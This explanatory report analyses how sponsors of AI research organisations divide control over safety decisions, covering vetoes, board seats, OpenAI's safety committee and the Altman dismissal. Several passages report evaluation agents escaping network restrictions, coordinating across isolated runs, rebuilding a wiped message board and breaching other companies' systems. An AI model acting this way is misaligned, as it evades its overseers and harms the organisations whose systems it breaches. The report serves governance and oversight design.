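# Who controls safety decisions in AI research organisations with several sponsors

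## Control rights, sponsors and safety decisions

Building an advanced AI system takes more money and computing power than most founders have, so AI research organisations usually rely on investors, corporate partners, foundations or governments for money, computing power or staff. These sponsors tend to want a say in return. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its owners now include a foundation, Microsoft, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and its own employees. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that seven governments announced in Paris on 2 December 2026, will combine public computing power with contributions from private companies.

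A control right is a power, held under a charter, contract, treaty or law, to make, block or reverse a decision, or to choose who makes it. It gives a sponsor's say legal force. Safety decisions are decisions to train, continue, use internally, release, delay or stop an AI system, or to set its tests and safeguards. Sponsors who share an organisation also divide power over these decisions, sometimes deliberately and sometimes as a by-product of a financing deal about something else. A joining developer, meaning an outside company or research team that brings in staff or models later, inherits the existing division.

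### Five kinds of control right

The right to decide is the simplest control right. Its holder can start or end something without anyone's permission. In a company, it belongs by default to the board of directors, which delegates most of it to the chief executive and, for research, to a technical lead such as a chief scientist or head of safety.

A right to block a decision can be an approval right, under which nothing proceeds until the holder agrees, or a stop right, under which the decision goes ahead unless the holder intervenes. The difference matters most when the holder is badly informed, because nobody can stop a training run they have never heard of, whereas an approval right forces the people who want the run to explain it. A decision that a charter or contract lists as needing a named party's consent is called a reserved matter. The legal scholar Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring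 of AI Startups* that start-up investors often hold vetoes over strategic decisions well before they have a majority on the board. They use them to guard against self-dealing and honest mistakes, for instance by blocking a funding round that seems to favour the founders' old friends. Safety is not the usual purpose of such vetoes, but a sponsor could negotiate one for it.

The right to appoint and remove people gives a sponsor indirect influence over decisions. In the normal path Weiss describes, the investor who leads a major funding round takes a board seat, the board shifts from founder control to an even split with a tie-breaker, and investors may end up with the majority. This is a slow and imprecise safety tool, but it has one large advantage: the person appointed can deal with situations that nobody thought to put in a contract.

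The right to fund is the power to grant or withhold the next instalment of money or computing time. It is a control right when a contract lets the sponsor withhold payment on stated conditions. If a laboratory would collapse without its cloud supplier, that dependence gives the supplier bargaining power rather than a right, though the bargaining power may well matter more.

The right to be informed barely fits the definition, since its holder decides nothing, but it belongs on the list because the other rights are nearly useless without information. Smaller investors often get information rights or an observer's place on the board, and Microsoft for a time had a non-voting observer at OpenAI. Some parties also have information but no power to act on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority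 to stop it are held by different parties with no structure connecting them, so independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

### Safety decisions in the order they arise

A model passes through roughly this sequence, although a laboratory may revisit any step:

1. Start a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. This commits the computing budget and fixes the data and the practice environments.
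2. Continue the run, or pause it when something odd turns up.
3. Use the model internally. Staff may set it to write code or run experiments, often as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools.
4. Release it, either as a service that the laboratory can switch off or as downloadable files that it cannot.
5. Stop it, by shutting down running agents or withdrawing a released service.
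6. Change the safety policy, the written rules that fix which tests and safeguards apply at every other step.

A sponsor's veto over release applies only once somebody proposes a release. A sponsor who wants one safety right might reasonably ask for this veto, since many people think of release as the moment of decision. But a laboratory could train a model, give it access to internal systems and use it to build a successor without triggering the veto.

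Drawing on a brief from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. None of these incidents resulted from a decision to release a model, so a sponsor with the power to veto releases would have had no occasion to use it.

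Other people's earlier decisions also shape what the holder of a release veto sees. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and the earlier ones they list include which evaluations the laboratory ran and which incidents it classed as minor. By the time the file reaches the veto holder, the laboratory has also spent the training budget, so a refusal is much more expensive than it would have been at the start.

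For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They found that participation is selective and concentrated in the early stages, and broadens after release. They studied who contributes, not who holds legal rights, but their findings suggest that a minor partner in an organisation that publishes its models openly may get most of its access when few safety decisions are left to make.

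Some safety decisions leave the organisation once it releases a model openly. OpenEuroLLM, a European group of universities and companies, published its Prelude 9B model together with the training data, source code and intermediate checkpoints, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. The group warned that the model had undergone no safety filtering and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further work. Whoever downloads the files now decides whether to follow that warning, and no member of the group can recall them.

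### What contracts leave open

Sponsors write down in advance who decides what, as far as they can. But as UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains in introducing incomplete contracts, nobody can write a contract that anticipates every future event that might matter. Something will happen that the parties did not list, and somebody will have to decide what to do about it.

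The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published a theory of ownership in 1986, which Hart later developed with John Moore. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* separates specific rights, which the parties spell out in a contract, from residual rights, which cover everything else. On their account, owning an asset means having bought the residual rights over it, so the owner can do as it likes with the asset in any matter the contract doesn't cover.

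Who holds control matters because it affects bargaining. Suppose a laboratory and a cloud company share a project, and the laboratory's staff could find an improvement worth 10 that only they know how to use with the model. The contract does not mention the improvement, so the two sides will have to negotiate, and we can assume they split the gains from agreeing equally. If the laboratory owns the model, it can use the improvement alone and keep the full 10. If the cloud company owns the model, neither side can use the improvement alone, and the laboratory gets 5. The laboratory would therefore spend 7 to find the improvement only if it owned the model. Ownership gives the owner more reason to invest, but it leaves the other party with less. Grossman and Hart accordingly concluded that one firm should buy another when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more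 than losing control lowers that of the seller's. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, by Hart, treats residual control as a good like any other, sometimes best held by one owner and sometimes best split between several.

"Best" in this theory means best for the parties. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not parties, and the bargain does not require either side to consider those people's losses. Founders who worry about this sometimes create a guardian body (a trust, foundation or committee with no profit interest) and give it control rights to protect the organisation's mission.

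The theory has faced serious criticism from specialists. According to the economics site VoxEU, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart himself to leave residual control rights out of nearly all his recent work. Roughly, they argue that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee what those events would be worth to them, and can then design a contract that induces each side to report honestly what has happened, so that gaps in the wording would do no harm. This argument looks less damaging to the theory in AI safety than in ordinary commerce, because sponsors of an AI laboratory may not agree even approximately on how harmful bad outcomes would be or how likely they are.

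Cases that funding agreements don't cover keep arising. After OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents had been using to communicate, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. A funding agreement from a few years earlier is unlikely to have a clause on whether the evaluations should have continued. In a Delaware company, which both OpenAI and Anthropic are, such a question falls by default to the directors, so whoever chooses the directors indirectly holds residual control. The European initiative, which has not yet opened, has a similar gap. Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* that the founders say they support open science but that their launch statement sets no licence terms for results, models or model parameters. Unless the founders settle this first, the people running the laboratory will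 decide whether to publish a model that worries them.

Paying for safety directly may not let a sponsor avoid these problems. UNSW describes a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, teachers who are rewarded heavily for test scores will neglect creativity. Benchmark results and revenue are easy to see, but the thoroughness of a safety test mostly isn't, so strong rewards for performance would probably pull effort away from testing. When sponsors can't measure the safety they want to pay for, the alternative is control over the decisions.

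The legal right to make a decision does not guarantee effective control over it. Economists call the right formal authority and the control real authority, which usually lies with whoever has the information. Weiss doubts guardian bodies because they often lack the expertise or leverage to stand up to founders and investors, even when they hold formal control.

### Four kinds of organisation

Anthropic is an investor-backed public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In an ordinary start-up, founders and investors divide control between them. Anthropic also gives some control to a guardian body, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

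Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the sole owner, so it holds residual control. The laboratory's leaders make the decisions Alphabet delegates to them, and a parent company can usually take back that authority.

BigScience, which built the BLOOM language model, was a research consortium, meaning that organisations pooled their work on a shared project. Linåker and colleagues report that it had more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations, that Hugging Face coordinated it, and that the French government subsidised access to the Jean-Zay supercomputer. With so many contributors, influence over a safety decision plausibly depends less on formal membership than on who coordinates the work and who supplies the computing power.

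EFAI is to be a laboratory shared by governments. According to Libnanews, the states plan to form a consortium that pools their computing capacity and becomes the shareholder of a non-profit company. The company would hire the researchers, pick the projects and divide the computing time among them. Neither entity exists yet. Libnanews attributes €800 million over five years to the private partners together and names two of them, the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes more than €800 million to those two companies alone. If Libnanews is right, there may be other private sponsors whose names are not yet public.

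The table lists the parties in the report's four main cases. OpenAI's percentages come from an overview of public information by jeanne-s (2026). They were correct as of March 2026, but shares issued since then may have changed them.

| Organisation | Owners | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (27%), OpenAI Foundation (26%, also the guardian body), employees (25%), SoftBank (11%), smaller investors | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
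| Anthropic | Founders and employees; investors including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Qatar Investment Authority | Long-Term Benefit Trust (the guardian body, through a special class of stock) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | The laboratory's own leadership and staff |
| European Future AI Initiative | Planned: a consortium of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland | European Commission, AMD, Schwarz Digits, an advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs |

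## Vetoes, approvals and the right to stop a model

If a veto holder does nothing, a laboratory that needs approval has to wait, but one that is free to proceed until told to stop can carry on. Inaction is likely to be common because veto holders are often part-time directors or sponsors with their own businesses to run.

### When nobody acts

American medical research relies on approval rights. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI research, institutions with federal research money must have an ethics board, and researchers cannot begin a study on human subjects until the board approves it. The board can delay a study by asking a question and waiting for the answer.

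Small changes in a contract can turn an approval right into something close to a stop right, or the reverse. A clause that treats ten days' silence as consent turns an approval right into a right to stop the model within ten days. A stop right becomes much stronger if the organisation must give notice and then wait a month before proceeding, because the holder hears of the plan while there is time to object.

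The safer default depends on the decision. Waiting to release a model or start a large training run costs money, but the sponsors can usually still go ahead later. Waiting is dangerous when agents are already running inside a company's network, and a rule requiring every sponsor's consent to a shutdown would leave them running while the sponsors deliberated. A sensible arrangement would therefore require several parties to approve starting something risky but let any one of them order a pause. Pauses can also do harm, especially once hospitals or businesses depend on a released service, so a pause ordered by one party should probably last days rather than months.

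### From trigger to appeal

A veto begins with a trigger, the event that brings a decision to the veto holder. It might be a test score, an amount of computing power or a proposal to release a model. Exact triggers are easy to apply but easy to stay just below. If review starts at a score of 70, a laboratory has a reason to submit a model that scores 69. Vague triggers leave the laboratory's staff to judge whether to tell the veto holder.

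The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which California let OpenAI restructure, requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or to certain changes in the company's charter. A notice that lacks the required information does not count as filed, so OpenAI gains nothing by sending an incomplete one early. The attorney general may also hire experts to examine the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. These terms do not give the attorney general a veto, but they leave time to go to court before the nonprofit consents.

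When it is unclear whether a model is safe, the decision to release it can depend on who has the burden of proof. Missing tests count against release if the laboratory has to show that the model is safe, but in favour of release if an objector has to show that it is dangerous. Sahoo and colleagues would put the burden on the objector by allowing a veto only for credible, documented risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company moving in the other direction by using safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

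A decision on whether to stop a model needs a voting rule and a time limit. Enforcement can be legal or technical. A court can order a company to honour a contract, but the order may come after the release, when an openly published model can no longer be recalled. A party that controls the servers or the encryption keys can act faster. If the losing side can appeal, the contract should specify whether the stop stays in force during the appeal, because otherwise the laboratory could release the model as soon as it files one.

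### How much does another veto add?

Suppose, for illustration, that three parties review every proposed release. Each catches an unsafe release with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.1. Their errors are independent.

Suppose three parties review each release independently, and each catches 70% of unsafe releases and mistakenly objects to 10% of safe ones. If any one party can block a release, an unsafe release passes only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. But the parties also block 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of safe releases, because one mistaken objection is enough. If two must agree to block, an unsafe release also passes when exactly one party catches the danger. That adds 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 18.9%, for a total of 21.6%. The parties then block only 2.8% of safe releases, because two mistaken objections to the same release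 are rare.

| Illustrative rule | Unsafe releases that pass | Safe releases that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Three parties judge alike from one report | 30% | 10% |

The best rule depends on how harmful an unsafe release would be compared with a needless refusal. Suppose one proposal in ten is unsafe. Out of 1,000 proposals, a rule that lets any one party block a release stops about 19 more unsafe releases than a rule that requires two, but also about 219 more safe ones. The one-party rule is better if an unsafe release is more than about twelve times as harmful as wrongly blocking a safe one. That seems very likely for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and much less likely for a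 chatbot that is occasionally rude.

These gains depend on the three parties making independent judgements. If they all rely on the laboratory's own test report and judge it the same way, they miss the same 30% of unsafe releases and object to the same 10% of safe ones, so the extra vetoes add nothing under any voting rule. Sponsors would then probably gain more by paying for a second set of tests than by negotiating another veto.

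The figures also change if each party is too busy to look at half the proposals. With stop rights, each party catches only 35% of unsafe releases, and 27.5% get past all three. If the laboratory needs approval from all three, an unsafe release passes only when every party looks at it and misses the danger, which happens about 0.3% of the time. But only 9.1% of safe releases would get through on time, and the laboratory would soon look for a way round the rule.

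### Deadlock and bargaining

Critics of vetoes worry about deadlock. If five sponsors must all consent, the most cautious or obstinate of them decides, and a rival laboratory with one owner may get ahead. A sponsor can also use a veto to bargain over something else. For example, a cloud company might cite safety to block a release it considers safe until the laboratory agrees to rent more of its computers. If each week's delay costs the laboratory $20 million, the cloud company could ask for nearly that much per week of delay.

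Vetoes can block safety measures too. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) before OpenAI does. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, this commitment was the top safety demand of Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, during Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project. Investors routinely hold rights of this general kind. In the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, a Microsoft executive testified that all the limited partners had rights over major decisions (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

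Deadlock does less harm when doing nothing is safe. If sponsors block a release, the model stays on the laboratory's servers and they can still approve it later. Sahoo and colleagues add that review should take 30 to 60 days, which is short for research that lasts years, but the delay matters more to a commercial laboratory that releases several models a year. They also argue that a veto is fair to competitors if everyone is subject to one, but a laboratory with cautious sponsors can't assume that its rivals have the same rule.

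To discourage sponsors from using a veto to bargain, the parties can allow objections only on safety grounds, require written reasons and send unresolved disputes to an independent referee by a fixed date. A determined sponsor can still find a safety reason for a commercial objection, but it must then defend that reason to someone who understands the subject. The parties can also give the veto to people who have no duty to the shareholders, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

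### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* described the committee in November 2025 as a four-person panel.

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the nonprofit and the for-profit company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require mitigations, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among Delaware's conditions. Without this power, the committee could only check whether staff had applied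 the company's rules correctly, and could not refuse a model because the rules missed something.

The memorandum also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a risky model because the company needed the revenue would breach this duty.

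The duty is harder to apply than it sounds, because a director could sincerely argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil the mission, and that staying ahead takes revenue. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, also points out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group fears that this could bias the committee towards speed, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the committee's members had weighed that gain. In the group's reading, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee failed to halt a dangerous release.

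The scope of all these rights depends on the meaning of "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. It counts everything that committee members do in that role as a safety and security matter. This covers issues the committee has already taken up, but it doesn't establish which issues the company should bring to it. The release of a model that can write malware clearly belongs there, but it is unclear whether a Pentagon contract or a cut in computing time for safety research does. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training runs. The committee may have power over training too, since it oversees practices in "model development", but the parties could easily have made that explicit. The details may be in the contract or in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish both in September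 2026.

In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had met no pushback, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that the committee's requests for information before a final review had delayed a model many other times. Lopatto and Field also reported the two formal requests from the courtroom. The informal delays are encouraging, because a company that holds a release while it answers the committee's questions is treating the committee's consent as necessary.

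The public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or over what risk. It also does not know how many models the committee passed without objection, or whether OpenAI changed anything during the delays. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that the company could easily accept. A refusal that seriously set OpenAI back would be better evidence of the committee's authority.

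OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, but its staff may have made that decision. The explanation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* came from the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope. In a November blog post, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before outside release. The determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. If "may" is accurate, then for many decisions the committee in practice has something closer to a right to stop a model, and it depends on staff to know when to use it. The unpublished contract could be stricter than the blog post.

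### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint veto several years earlier. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft wrote that the companies had already put several frontier models through this process.

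The board reportedly never got to decide its best-known case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In the NZ Herald's version of the article, Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

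Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. A later version of the article, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted, says Shaw "initially" denied the claims, which suggests that Microsoft changed its position.

Other accounts mostly support Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Microsoft was publicly testing its Bing chatbot in India in the November before launch, and the chatbot's early problems were already evident. This confirms that there was a test but not which model it used. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, and he had told them that the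 joint board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. The *New Yorker* investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

These accounts may share sources, so they can't be treated as fully independent. The test probably used an OpenAI model, and Microsoft probably lacked the board's approval. It is less clear how hard OpenAI resisted. It may have objected beforehand and then let the matter drop.

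TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified about the board in the lawsuit, said the model in the test posed no huge risk but that OpenAI needed strong precedents for more powerful ones. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, but that comparison has no bearing on whether the board's approval was binding.

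The companies had agreed on what would trigger a review and who would conduct it, but enforcement was weak. OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft owned the search engine, so Microsoft could probably run the test without anyone's help. Once the test had begun, the board could only use its approval right to stop it, and did not do so. A technical lock would have helped more than stricter wording. For instance, the companies could have kept the model's files encrypted until each had supplied a key.

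### The right to change the rule

A party that can rewrite a safety rule can change it instead of breaking it. Sponsors can easily overlook this when they negotiate, because the policy in force when they sign looks strict enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company applies as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the previous version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board of directors approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation gave the trust much less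 power than a veto would have, since the board could approve changes over its objections.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a laboratory that pauses while equally capable rivals continue may reduce its own contribution to the danger without making the world much safer. But a sponsor who invested because of the pledge had no assurance that it would survive a board vote.

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, governs when a model is safe enough to release. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the newer one narrower.

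| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such assignment |
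| Models in internal use | Covers them | Applies largely to external deployment |

OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework, so commitments found only in the older one presumably have less legal force. The group therefore doubts OpenAI's commitment to them. A more charitable explanation is that any company's lawyers promise less where a breach brings a fine. OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in force and paused some training and evaluation when its Astra model approached the critical level for cyber capability.

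OpenAI's framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, because the company had planned to add them before any model reached it. By September 2026 OpenAI had classed Astra as critical and restarted its largest training run. It had promised an update in August but had not yet published one.

It is unclear whether the nonprofit could block a weaker Preparedness Framework. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission, its governance guidelines or the special rights of the nonprofit's shares. That list does not include the Preparedness Framework. The committee's general approval right may cover it, but that again depends on what "safety and security" means. The nonprofit can also change the committee's authority, provided it notifies the attorney general before any material change. A sponsor could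 avoid this doubt by making the safety policy a reserved matter and requiring consent only for changes that weaken it, so that improvements are not delayed.

### Conditions for an effective veto

Sahoo and colleagues propose conditions for a legitimate and effective veto. The triggers should be fixed in advance, and a committee should make binding decisions by vote. People who lose should be able to appeal, each veto should come up for reconsideration, and nobody should suffer retaliation for refusing. They wrote with military uses of university research in mind, but most of the conditions also apply to AI research organisations with several sponsors.

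The paper's mathematical support for vetoes is thin. Its toy model has six actors in a chain of responsibility, with a coordination probability of 0.95 per actor, which makes the enforceable share of responsibility 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. If the chain has a binding veto, the model sets that share at 100%. Competition also drives restraint down to 15% on the default values when there is no veto, but with a veto the model sets restraint at whatever level the rule requires. The model therefore assumes that the veto holder knows what is happening and that everyone obeys, and neither seems to have been true in the India case.

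The paper describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a partial success, since the number of nuclear-armed states rose from five to nine rather than to the 20 or 30 that some models predicted. It attributes this partly to mandatory inspections. But inspectors relied to some extent on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find covert programmes, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003. A sponsor who wants an effective veto should probably also ask for inspection rights and check what happens if another party leaves.

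The Deployment Safety Board failed despite having fixed triggers. Sahoo and colleagues want such triggers mainly to keep vetoes from turning into censorship, which is a fair concern in a university. In an AI laboratory, though, the worst surprises may be ones that nobody thought to list. Triggers would work better there as a minimum. Cases that met one would always go to the veto holder, who could also call in anything else that looked worrying. Sahoo and colleagues would also limit vetoes to transfer and deployment, leaving research exempt. That would exclude training and internal testing, the stages at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The limit also fits badly with open models, because publishing the files is itself a form of deployment.

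The paper's sample committee needs five of its eight members to agree on a veto. If the eight were independent and as accurate as the parties in the illustration above, that rule would let about 19% of unsafe releases pass and block almost no safe ones. Requiring only three votes would let about 1% of unsafe releases pass and block about 4% of safe ones. The five-vote threshold suits people who mainly fear abuse of the veto, but it looks too high for a dangerous model. Real committee members would share information and blind spots, so both rules would do worse than these figures.

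The sample committee also has 30 days to deliberate, which is far too slow if agents are already attacking another company. The stop should take effect immediately, before the committee deliberates, and stay in place during any appeal. The paper's annual reconsideration makes sense, since a model that is too dangerous this year may be acceptable once defences improve. But the contract should require a fresh decision to lift the stop, so that it doesn't lapse if the committee fails to meet.

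## Board seats and the power to replace directors

A sponsor that cannot get a veto over each risky step may instead try to control who sits on the board, because the directors decide nearly everything not covered by a veto.

### From the boardroom to the model

Suppose a cloud company invests in a laboratory with seven directors. If it gets the right to send an observer, that person can read the board papers and speak at meetings but cannot vote, and the directors can usually ask observers to leave while they take legal advice. If it gets a board seat, its representative has one vote in seven, which decides a question only when the other six directors split evenly. Directors of a Delaware company owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever nominated them, so a director from the cloud company might have to support a move to a cheaper cloud supplier.

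A sponsor that can appoint four of the seven directors has much more control, even if none of its own staff attend meetings. The right to remove directors matters about as much as the right to appoint them. If an appointee changes their mind, a sponsor with removal rights can replace that director before the next vote instead of waiting for the term to end. Directors who know this will probably take the sponsor's views seriously even without an explicit threat.

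Even a majority on the board affects safety decisions only indirectly. If trustees who appoint the majority learn of a training run they consider too dangerous, they have no right to cancel it. They can urge their directors to act, and the directors can order the chief executive to stop the run, replace a chief executive who refuses, or adopt a stricter safety policy. If the directors disagree with the trustees, the trustees must first replace them. That could take weeks, and at each stage someone who knows the model better than the trustees do may talk them out of it, rightly or wrongly. Choosing directors is a reasonable way to influence slow matters such as the safety policy, the testing budget and the choice of chief executive, but a poor way to stop AI agents that are already attacking a network.

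Dismissing a chief executive is also too drastic a response to most safety disagreements. Few boards would fire a successful chief executive for refusing to delay a model's release by two months, and the chief executive knows it. OpenAI's board is the best-known example of one that dismissed its chief executive.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had almost complete formal control of the for-profit subsidiary that built its models. They also chose their own successors, so investors in the subsidiary had no vote on who the directors were. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

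On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). People still dispute the underlying reasons. An independent review found a breakdown in trust. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which summarises a paper critical of guardian bodies, describes the directors' reasons as apparently in part about safety. These explanations are compatible, because directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. Hagey's account, in which Altman did not tell the directors about Microsoft's test in India, fits both.

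The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman took effect at once, and no investor could vote to reverse it. But 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which was willing to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after his dismissal, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

OpenAI's employees had no control rights, but their threat to leave changed what the directors could achieve with theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that the directors valued OpenAI under a more cautious chief executive at 10, OpenAI under Altman at 4, and an empty OpenAI, with its researchers doing the same work at Microsoft, at 0. When they voted to remove Altman, they presumably thought they were choosing between 10 and 4. After the staff threatened to leave, the choice was between 4 and 0. The directors kept their formal authority but could no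 longer gain anything by using it.

The employee revolt is weak evidence about whether Altman was running OpenAI safely. Many employees received part of their pay in equity, so they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, whatever they thought of the directors' complaint.

One case also doesn't show that a board can never remove a popular chief executive. The directors' public explanation was brief, and a specific, documented complaint might have kept more of the staff on their side. But building support beforehand would have meant confiding in senior employees, any of whom could have warned Altman. The directors could have used their authority more narrowly, for instance by ordering a delay to a release. Employees would have been much less likely to resign over a two-month delay, although directors who distrusted their chief executive might have doubted that he would carry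 out the order faithfully.

A sponsor that relies on the power to dismiss a chief executive should ask whether the laboratory could still function a week after using it, and who would hire the staff if they left.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, uses its Class N shares to appoint all of the company's directors and can use them to remove directors. According to the paper that EIN Presswire summarises, the Foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

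The overlap between the two boards helps the Foundation's directors, who hear about the company's problems first-hand. But it also makes their power to remove the company's directors awkward to use. If the company's board approved a release that the Foundation should have resisted, the people able to remove those directors would be nearly the same people who had voted for the release. To use the power, they would have to conclude that they had acted wrongly themselves.

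Directors who sit on both boards have consistent duties on safety and security, where the company's directors must ignore shareholders' returns. On other matters, they may consider profit when acting as the company's board but must serve the charity's purpose when acting as the Foundation's. A decision to cut the team that tests models could be treated as a safety matter or as one of these other matters.

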